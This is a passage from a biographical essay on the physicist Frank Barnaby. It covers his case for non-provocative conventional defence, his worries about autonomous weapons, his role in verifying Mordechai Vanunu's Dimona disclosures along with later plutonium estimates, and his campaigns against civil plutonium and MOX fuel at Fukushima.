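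Barnaby proposed stopping the invasion with cheap, accurate conventional weapons instead. If a tank costs $2 million and an anti-tank missile $20,000, the defender spends $80,000 on missiles for each tank destroyed even if only one missile in four destroys its target, so the attacker can't win that exchange by buying more tanks.

This would be a non-provocative defence, able to repel an invasion but not to mount one. Barnaby and Boeker's definition required an army's weapons, training, supply system, manuals and even academy textbooks to make it, taken together, visibly incapable of attack. The other side would then have nothing to fear from it and less reason to arm or strike first.

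Anders Boserup, Barnaby's co-editor in the Pugwash years, argued in Peace Magazine's *Nonprovocative Defence* that both sides would want to fire first in a crisis, because the cruise and Pershing missiles stationed in Europe threatened the other side and were easy to destroy before they left their bases. He preferred infantry spread thinly over a wide area, which would not threaten anyone across the border or offer a target worth a surprise attack.

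Some generals also wanted stronger conventional forces. In 1982 Robert Neild observed in *Conventional Defence* that both Rogers and Mary Kaldor, a leading campaigner for unilateral nuclear disarmament, were calling for them, and described the two as "strange bedfellows". But they wanted different forces. In 1984 NATO adopted a plan, championed by Rogers, to use the new missiles against Warsaw Pact reinforcements deep inside Eastern Europe. An invader could also use missiles with that range to destroy airfields and bridges at the start of an attack.

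### Objections

The same weapon can serve defence or attack, even at short range. In October 1973 Egyptian infantry who had just crossed the Suez Canal destroyed many Israeli tanks with portable Soviet missiles, using a defensive weapon to protect their own offensive. Barnaby and Boeker could answer that this is why they judged the army as a whole. Egypt also needed bridges, tanks and air defences, and a country without bridging equipment or large tank forces would struggle to go far. This answer is fairly convincing for a land invasion but less so for bombardment, which requires only a long-range drone or missile.

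The missiles were also more expensive than a simple comparison with tanks suggests, because they needed sensors, launchers, radios and crews. Rogers wanted NATO countries to raise defence spending by 4 per cent a year in real terms to pay for the new technology. Carl Builder of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that replacing a nuclear weapon with a smart one would multiply the cost by three to five or more. Barnaby could fairly reply that a lower price is a poor reason to choose nuclear weapons that would destroy the country they were defending.

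Another critic, Flanagan, doubted that the arrangement would last if the Soviet Union changed its mind. A reviewer for Science for Peace, a Canadian organisation, replied that the Soviet Union would need longer to rebuild its offensive forces than NATO would need to adjust its defences. That is plausible for tank divisions, which are hard to hide, but NATO governments would have to agree on what they were seeing and act on it. Randall Forsberg, who had worked at SIPRI under Barnaby, sympathised with the idea but argued that Europe could not settle the matter separately from arms control elsewhere.

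Nuclear threats were a more basic problem. Anti-tank missiles cannot protect Hamburg from a nuclear warhead, so a government with only conventional forces might hold its border and still have to give in. Richard Smoke's companion essay, *For a NATO Defensive Deterrent* (1988), addressed this by having NATO keep secure retaliatory nuclear forces to deter the other side from using nuclear weapons. NATO would fight with conventional weapons alone for as long as the enemy did, using forces capable only of defence.

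Smoke called this goal consistent with Barnaby's, which is true if Barnaby's immediate aim was to remove battlefield nuclear weapons and the need to use them first. But it falls well short of the complete nuclear disarmament Barnaby had wanted since his Pugwash days. It also depends on retaliatory forces staying safe, whereas Barnaby had predicted at SIPRI that submarines would become easy to find. They didn't, so Smoke's version is more practical. Conventional defence could replace the threat to use nuclear weapons first, but neither man had a way for it to replace the threat of nuclear retaliation.

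Some disarmers thought that Barnaby's approach conceded too much to the military. In the mid-1980s, *Disarmament means disarmament*, an article in Peace News, argued for "social defence", in which people protect their rights and institutions by nonviolent resistance, and compared it to the British miners' fight to keep their pits open. The article admitted that no British government was likely to adopt social defence, since people could use the same methods against the state.

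Governments adopted part of what Barnaby wanted. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced he would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with river-crossing units, which an army needs mainly for attack. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which Russia left in 2023, then limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, the main weapons of a surprise offensive. Barnaby was one of many people who had argued for such a change. The West German researcher Horst Afheldt had proposed a network of small anti-tank units in the 1970s, and Neild and Boserup belonged to a Pugwash group that wrote to Gorbachev about defensive forces in 1987.

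The war in Ukraine has tested the military side of the argument. In 2022 Ukrainian soldiers with portable missiles and artillery helped to stop Russian armoured columns outside Kyiv, and small drones have since made it very dangerous for either army to mass tanks. Barnaby was right that cheap, accurate weapons can stop an armoured invasion. But they did not deter this one, and Russian nuclear threats made Western governments hesitate over which weapons to send. Ukraine's failed offensive in 2023 exposed another difficulty. A defender has to attack to retake lost territory, which a purely defensive army can't do.

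### Killing without regret

Publishers Weekly reported that Barnaby also worried about how automated weapons would tell combatants from noncombatants, and whether letting machines kill people "with nonchalance and without regret" would bring an age of "new barbarism".

Even an accurate targeting system can make many mistakes when most of the things it examines are harmless. Suppose an area contains 100 enemy tanks and 5,000 other vehicles, and the computer recognises 90 per cent of the tanks but mistakes 3 per cent of the other vehicles for tanks. It will attack 90 tanks and 150 other vehicles. Telling fighters from civilians is harder still, because a guerrilla and a farmer may look alike.

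The roboticist Noel Sharkey made a fuller version of this argument in 2012. He wrote that even if sensors could distinguish civilians from uniformed soldiers, machines would lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that the decision requires. He suspected that computers might never match people at it. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, but a soldier must also recognise when an enemy is wounded or trying to surrender, which often depends on understanding the situation as well as seeing it.

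The worry about regret is harder to assess. Regret can restrain soldiers, but fear, anger and the wish for revenge drive some of them to murder, and machines don't have those either. In a study for the US Army Research Office, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that engineers could program lethal robots to follow the laws of war. He may be right, but Barnaby's concern seems better justified by the fact that a robot will follow whatever rules its owner has given it, even if they lead it to shoot civilians, which a soldier can refuse to do.

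He also asked how anyone would define victory in a war between machines, and why the generals shouldn't just settle it by playing computer games. Donald Christiansen, a former editor of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, repeated the questions in an article for IEEE-USA, an association of American engineers. He set them against a vision he attributed to General William Westmoreland in 1969, of robots fighting each other in an area without people. (In his well-known speech that October, Westmoreland actually talked about finding and destroying enemy troops.)

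The game in Barnaby's joke couldn't settle a real war because the loser would have no reason to accept the result. A country whose robots have lost still has its people, its remaining weapons and perhaps a nuclear arsenal. Christiansen expected the losing side to turn to attacking civilians, so he did not think wars fought wholly between machines were realistic.

Barnaby's hopes for non-provocative defence and his fears about automated warfare involved much of the same equipment. The two are compatible as long as a person chooses each target, because non-provocative defence needs accurate weapons but not autonomous ones. However, an army that relies on stopping tanks within minutes of their crossing the border has a strong reason to save time by letting the computer fire without waiting for a person.

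### Reception and the test of the forecast

*Publishers Weekly* found Barnaby persuasive in arguing that non-provocative defence made more sense than the superpowers' offensive strategies. Albert Bottoms (1987) reviewed the book for the *Naval War College Review*, the journal of the US Navy's college for senior officers.

Barnaby had forecast fully automated war in 20 or 30 years, which meant between 2006 and 2016. By then the United States had the video screens and unmanned aircraft he had described, with more than 7,000 drones by 2011, according to IEEE-USA. A Predator could stay over a target for 14 hours and fire two missiles. But a remote pilot still decided when to fire, and large numbers of soldiers were still fighting on the ground in Iraq and Afghanistan. Barnaby predicted full automation too early, but he was much closer on the equipment, even though robots could barely follow a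 road when he wrote.

Forty years after the book, people still steer many of the drones in Ukraine, although some can complete an attack without a human operator. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported activists' view that armies had already used drones able to strike independently in some conflicts, but not yet widely. Diplomats in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord on such weapons by 2028. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether any rules will be binding. The talks take place under a convention with 128 member states, any of which can block a decision.

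## Vanunu, plutonium and the Oxford Research Group, 1986–2020

In September 1986 the *Sunday Times* asked Barnaby to question Mordechai Vanunu. Vanunu had spent nearly ten years as a technician at Dimona, Israel's secret nuclear site in the Negev Desert. For much of that time he worked in an underground plant that separated plutonium from reactor fuel. He had brought out notes and about 60 photographs he had taken secretly on two nights in September 1985.

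The newspaper, which had bought the forged Hitler diaries three years earlier, had reason to be careful and wanted Barnaby to look for scientific flaws in the story. His Aldermaston training allowed him to ask how each process worked and check whether the answers were consistent. He found no flaws and called the testimony "totally convincing". According to *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986), he also said the flow rates Vanunu quoted confirmed how much plutonium the plant was making. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, studied the photographs and a transcript and agreed that Israel had a fully developed weapons programme.

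The story, published on 5 October, put Israel's output at 40 kilograms of plutonium a year and its arsenal at 100 to 200 weapons, about ten times the earlier estimates. By then Vanunu had disappeared. In Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam recalls that Vanunu grew irritated as the paper delayed publication to check his account further, and began taking walks alone. He met a woman who called herself Cindy, and on 30 September he flew with her to Rome, where Israeli agents kidnapped him.

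### How much plutonium Israel made

The physicists Glaser and Miller, in *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor*, later worked through Vanunu's figures. At one stage of the process, about 35 litres of solution flowed through the plant every hour, and each litre held 170 to 180 milligrams of plutonium. The plant ran day and night for 242 days a year:

35 litres × 24 hours × 242 days × 0.17 to 0.18 grams = 34.6 to 36.6 kilograms a year

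The newspaper based its figure of 40 kilograms on a different observation. Vanunu had said that workers produced nine pieces of plutonium metal a week, each weighing 130 grams. The two figures agree if about a tenth of the metal was scrap that the plant had recovered and reused.

A reactor's plutonium output depends mainly on how much heat it produces. Glaser and Miller calculated that Dimona made 0.96 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. They assumed that the reactor, unlike the separation plant, ran for the equivalent of 270 full days a year:

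36,000 grams ÷ (0.96 grams × 270 days) = about 140 megawatts

Most published reports put the reactor's power at about 70 megawatts, which by the same formula would yield only 18 kilograms of plutonium a year. At 5 kilograms per bomb, Israel could have made about seven weapons a year at the higher power and fewer than four at the lower. A few dozen bombs would be enough for a last resort, so a much faster build-up would suggest that Israel also wanted nuclear weapons for the battlefield.

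Barnaby took up that question in *The Invisible Bomb* (1989), his book on the nuclear arms race in the Middle East, with chapters on the purpose of Israel's weapons, the Arab states and the Palestine Liberation Organization. He wrote that Israel had raised the reactor's power "presumably to about 150" megawatts. He was right to say "presumably", because a reactor running at twice the power has twice as much heat to get rid of, and satellite pictures show the same cooling towers at Dimona since the early 1970s. Israel could have improved the equipment inside the towers. The plant may instead have been working through a backlog of old fuel, but that can't easily explain such high output over the roughly eight years Vanunu described.

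Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021) favoured the lower output in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*. They used a flow of 20.9 litres an hour, which Vanunu had given as the standard rate. That flow gives about 21 kilograms of plutonium a year, which they rounded down to 20 to allow for interruptions, and implies a reactor power of 86 megawatts. They judged the higher figure of 35 to 40 kilograms "most likely incorrect". Workers may have been recasting plutonium from older weapons without Vanunu knowing it, which could explain the higher figure.

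The estimates of Israel's total production have changed much less. Glaser and Miller put it at 800 ± 125 kilograms by 2010, and the 2021 study put it at 830 ± 100 kilograms by the end of 2020. Both totals allow for a range of guesses about how hard Israel has run the reactor since Vanunu left. For the years up to 1986, however, the newer figures total only about 390 kilograms. That would be enough for 78 bombs at 5 kilograms each, or for 97 at the 4 kilograms the *Sunday Times* assumed, which is just below the newspaper's lowest estimate.

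Specialists now broadly agree with Barnaby that Vanunu's information was genuine. However, Barnaby's estimate of annual plutonium output was probably wrong by a factor of nearly two. Vanunu could quote a flow rate exactly without knowing whether it was typical of the whole year.

### The trial and the prison notebooks

Israel tried Vanunu behind closed doors. The Christian Science Monitor's *Vanunu trial puts Israeli nuclear policy on stand* (1987) reported that his lawyer planned to call five expert witnesses on the dangers of nuclear weapons and the illegality of building them without international supervision. Barnaby gave evidence for the defence. His position was awkward because vouching for Vanunu's accuracy also confirmed that Vanunu had given away real secrets. But the defence needed the secrets to be real, since it wanted to argue that a citizen may sometimes break the law to expose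 something worse.

Shimon Peres, who had been prime minister when Vanunu was seized, reportedly testified that Vanunu had done great harm to the country's security, according to JTA's *Peres Testifies in Vanunu Trial* (1988). In trial records released years later and reported by J. Weekly, Peres said the disclosures had spurred hostile countries to try to "even the balance". Vanunu told the court he had wanted to force the government to scrutinise the programme more closely. In March 1988 the judges convicted him of aiding the enemy and of espionage and sentenced him to 18 years. They published only one sentence of the 60-page verdict, so their view of Barnaby is unknown outside the court.

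When Vanunu left prison in April 2004, the government barred him from going abroad for a year and from talking to foreigners. He petitioned the High Court, and Barnaby supplied a written opinion dated 14 June. Secrecy News' *Physicists Speak Up for Mordechai Vanunu* (2004) quotes Barnaby as saying that Vanunu had only "an elementary grasp" of nuclear physics and engineering, as one would expect of a technician. Barnaby added that Israel must have changed its weapons considerably since 1985, so Vanunu's knowledge could be of no value to anyone. He also said the questioning in 1986 had drawn out everything Vanunu had to tell. Joseph Rotblat, Barnaby's old colleague from Pugwash, filed a supporting statement.

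The government replied that Vanunu still had unpublished secrets and meant to reveal them. In a 1998 letter from prison he had promised to publish everything he knew about Israel's nuclear weapons. Guards searching his cell before his release found notebooks in which he had reconstructed Dimona's installations and processes from memory, with many diagrams, and had translated the Hebrew text into English. His lawyers said he had done this to exercise his mind. In *HCJ 5211/04* (2004), the Supreme Court of Israel found this explanation strange and did not believe it. The judges heard the government's experts without Vanunu or his lawyers present, accepted that the notebooks contained secrets he had never published, and dismissed the petition on 26 July.

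Barnaby could not have known that he had heard everything in 1986, because Vanunu may have left out things he was not asked about. Barnaby's argument that the information was old was stronger, but its age did not make all of it harmless, because Israel still runs the same reactor and a building's layout can stay the same for decades. Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the notebooks. Vanunu's lawyers also argued that the government wanted to deter others from talking, and a former intelligence colonel told The Washington Times (2004) much the same after the ruling. Years later the High Court again kept the restrictions in place, as Israel Hayom's *High Court affirms restrictions on nuclear spy Mordechai Vanunu* reported.

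### Plutonium from power stations

Barnaby joined the Oxford Research Group in 1994 as its consultant on nuclear issues. His main subject there was civil plutonium, which comes from power-station fuel. In 1969 he had welcomed nuclear power and trusted inspectors to keep its plutonium out of bombs. Now he wanted countries to stop separating it. Countries had originally separated plutonium to fuel breeder reactors, but that reason had largely disappeared. Companies mixed some of it with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for ordinary reactors, and the rest piled up in stores.

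The nuclear industry replied that this reactor-grade plutonium was of little use to bomb-makers. Israel removed its fuel after about three months, when nearly all the plutonium in it was plutonium-239. Power companies leave fuel in a reactor for several years, so some of the plutonium absorbs more neutrons and turns into heavier forms. These give off heat and stray neutrons, which make a weapon harder to design and less predictable. The industry could also point out that no country was known to have built its arsenal from reactor-grade plutonium.

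Barnaby maintained that reactor-grade plutonium was still usable in a weapon, and the American government has said the same. In 1977 it disclosed that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. In 1997 its Department of Energy concluded that both states and terrorist groups could make a weapon from the material. Sceptics reply that the United States has never published the exact make-up of the plutonium it tested, which came from Britain and may have been purer than what modern power stations produce. That weakens the test as evidence, but the 1997 conclusion did not depend on the test alone. The industry was right that a government wanting reliable weapons would prefer better material, but a terrorist group wanting a single explosion might accept reactor-grade plutonium.

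The industry also relied on international inspectors to notice if any plutonium went missing, which is difficult in a large plant. If a plant separates 7,000 kilograms a year and can measure its plutonium to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 70 kilograms, enough for 14 bombs. Inspectors add cameras and seals because they can't rely on the accounts alone. In April 2005 operators at Thorp, the large British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking for months without their noticing. Some 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel, containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium, had leaked into a sealed concrete cell. The liquid had stayed there and nobody had stolen any.

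Britain stopped reprocessing in 2022. In January 2025 its government decided to prepare its stockpile of about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium for burial instead of using it as fuel. Barnaby had wanted reprocessing to end, though high costs and a shortage of customers probably did more to end it than fear of theft.

### Warnings about terrorism

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Barnaby took his argument to a wider public in *How to Build a Nuclear Bomb* (2003), which also covers chemical and biological weapons. The title suggests a manual, which left the book open to the complaint that it might help the people Barnaby was warning about. He wrote it to persuade governments to guard dangerous materials better and produce less of them. In *The Future of Terror* (2007), he discussed what forms terrorism might take next and how governments could prevent them.

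Other specialists gave similar warnings. In 2004 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged that, if governments carried on as they were, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not. No such attack has happened anywhere, and terrorists have continued to kill mostly with guns, explosives, knives and vehicles.

The American political scientist John Mueller thought such warnings badly exaggerated. He listed about twenty obstacles that a group would have to overcome, from obtaining the material to delivering the bomb undetected. If it had an even chance at each, its chance of overcoming all twenty would be about one in a million. This calculation treats the obstacles as independent, but a group with enough money and skill to get past the first ten would probably have a better than even chance at the eleventh. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that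 released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had both money and skill. It killed 13 people, far fewer than a more effective attack could have killed. This suggests that Barnaby was right about the intentions of such groups, but it also supports Mueller's view that they would find it difficult to carry them out.

Governments can do more to restrict access to the material than to strengthen any other obstacle to an attack, so Barnaby's advice to stop separating plutonium made sense even if an attack was very unlikely.

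### MOX fuel at Fukushima

Barnaby also thought MOX fuel could make reactors less safe. In September 1999, 32 assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) made by the Belgian company Belgonucleaire arrived at the Fukushima Daiichi power station for use in reactor 3. Over 850 people went to court on 9 August 2000 to stop the station's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), from using them, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *The Impact of a Possible MOX Fuel Accident at Fukushima I-3*. They suspected that Belgonucleaire had falsified its measurements of the fuel pellets, as British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) had recently admitted doing with fuel for another Japanese power station.

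TEPCO said inspectors had not needed to reject any of the Belgian pellets for being the wrong size. It attributed this to Belgonucleaire's excellent quality control, but also cited the lack of rejects as proof of that quality control. The plaintiffs thought the lack of rejects was suspicious. Hideyuki Koyama, a mathematics lecturer who had earlier exposed the BNFL falsification, analysed the figures for them.

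Barnaby's subject was plutonium spots, small clumps left in a fuel pellet when the powders mix unevenly. More fission takes place in a clump than around it, so it gets hotter and releases more gas, which could help damage the fuel rod in an accident. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Lawsuit Against the Use of MOX Fuel at Fukushima I-3* announced that he would testify on 26 December 2000, though later accounts date his evidence to 2001. In December 2000 he also published a study for the Oxford Research Group and Greenpeace with the American physicist Edwin Lyman. WISE (2001), an anti-nuclear information service, reported his view that the fuel would significantly increase the risk of a catastrophic accident.

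Green Action's *Japanese Citizens Challenge Quality of COGEMA MOX Fuel* (2001) reports that a Japanese study published in March 2001 found the spots in Belgonucleaire's fuel, but found more in fuel from another manufacturer using the same process. The finding does not show how much the spots added to the risk. By 2001, French power stations had used MOX fuel for more than ten years without a serious accident.

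Greenpeace later credited Barnaby's evidence with delaying the loading of the fuel for over ten years, and so making the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 less severe. TEPCO had planned to load it in April 2001, but Fukushima's governor, Eisaku Sato, refused to allow it that February, before the court had ruled. Barnaby may have influenced Sato, who had followed the case with great interest, but Sato had other reasons, including the BNFL scandal and a 1999 accident at the Tokaimura fuel plant that killed two workers. Asahi's *Fukushima Governor Formally Announces Rescinding of Prior Approval for Pluthermal Program* (2002) reported that he withdrew his earlier approval in September 2002, after TEPCO admitted covering up faults at its reactors.

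The use of MOX fuel was also delayed elsewhere in Japan. Voters in the village of Kariwa, beside another TEPCO power station, rejected it in a referendum in May 2001. No Japanese power company used it until 2009, when Genkai 3, a reactor on the southern island of Kyushu, began to do so, according to The Japan Times' *Court denies injunction against MOX fuel use in Saga reactor* (2016). TEPCO finally loaded the Belgian fuel at Fukushima in August 2010. That was almost eleven years after its delivery but less than ten after Barnaby's evidence, so Greenpeace's figure includes more than a year of delay before he testified.

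Reactor 3 therefore contained MOX fuel when the tsunami struck in March 2011, in 32 of the core's 548 assemblies, or about 6 per cent. If TEPCO had started loading MOX in 2001, it might have reached about a third of the core by then, so Greenpeace was right that the delay reduced the amount of plutonium in the reactor. The delay probably had little effect on the disaster. The tsunami knocked out the cooling, and reactors 1 and 2 melted down without any MOX fuel. Most of the public's radiation exposure came from iodine and caesium, which escape easily from overheated fuel, whereas very little plutonium got out.

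### Other work and death

Barnaby occasionally worked on other subjects. He had a brief role in disarming the M-19, a Colombian guerrilla movement that gave up its weapons in March 1990 and became a political party. He later edited *The International Journal of Human Rights*, which began publication in 1997. He remained active on nuclear issues after he retired, and died on 1 August 2020 at 92.
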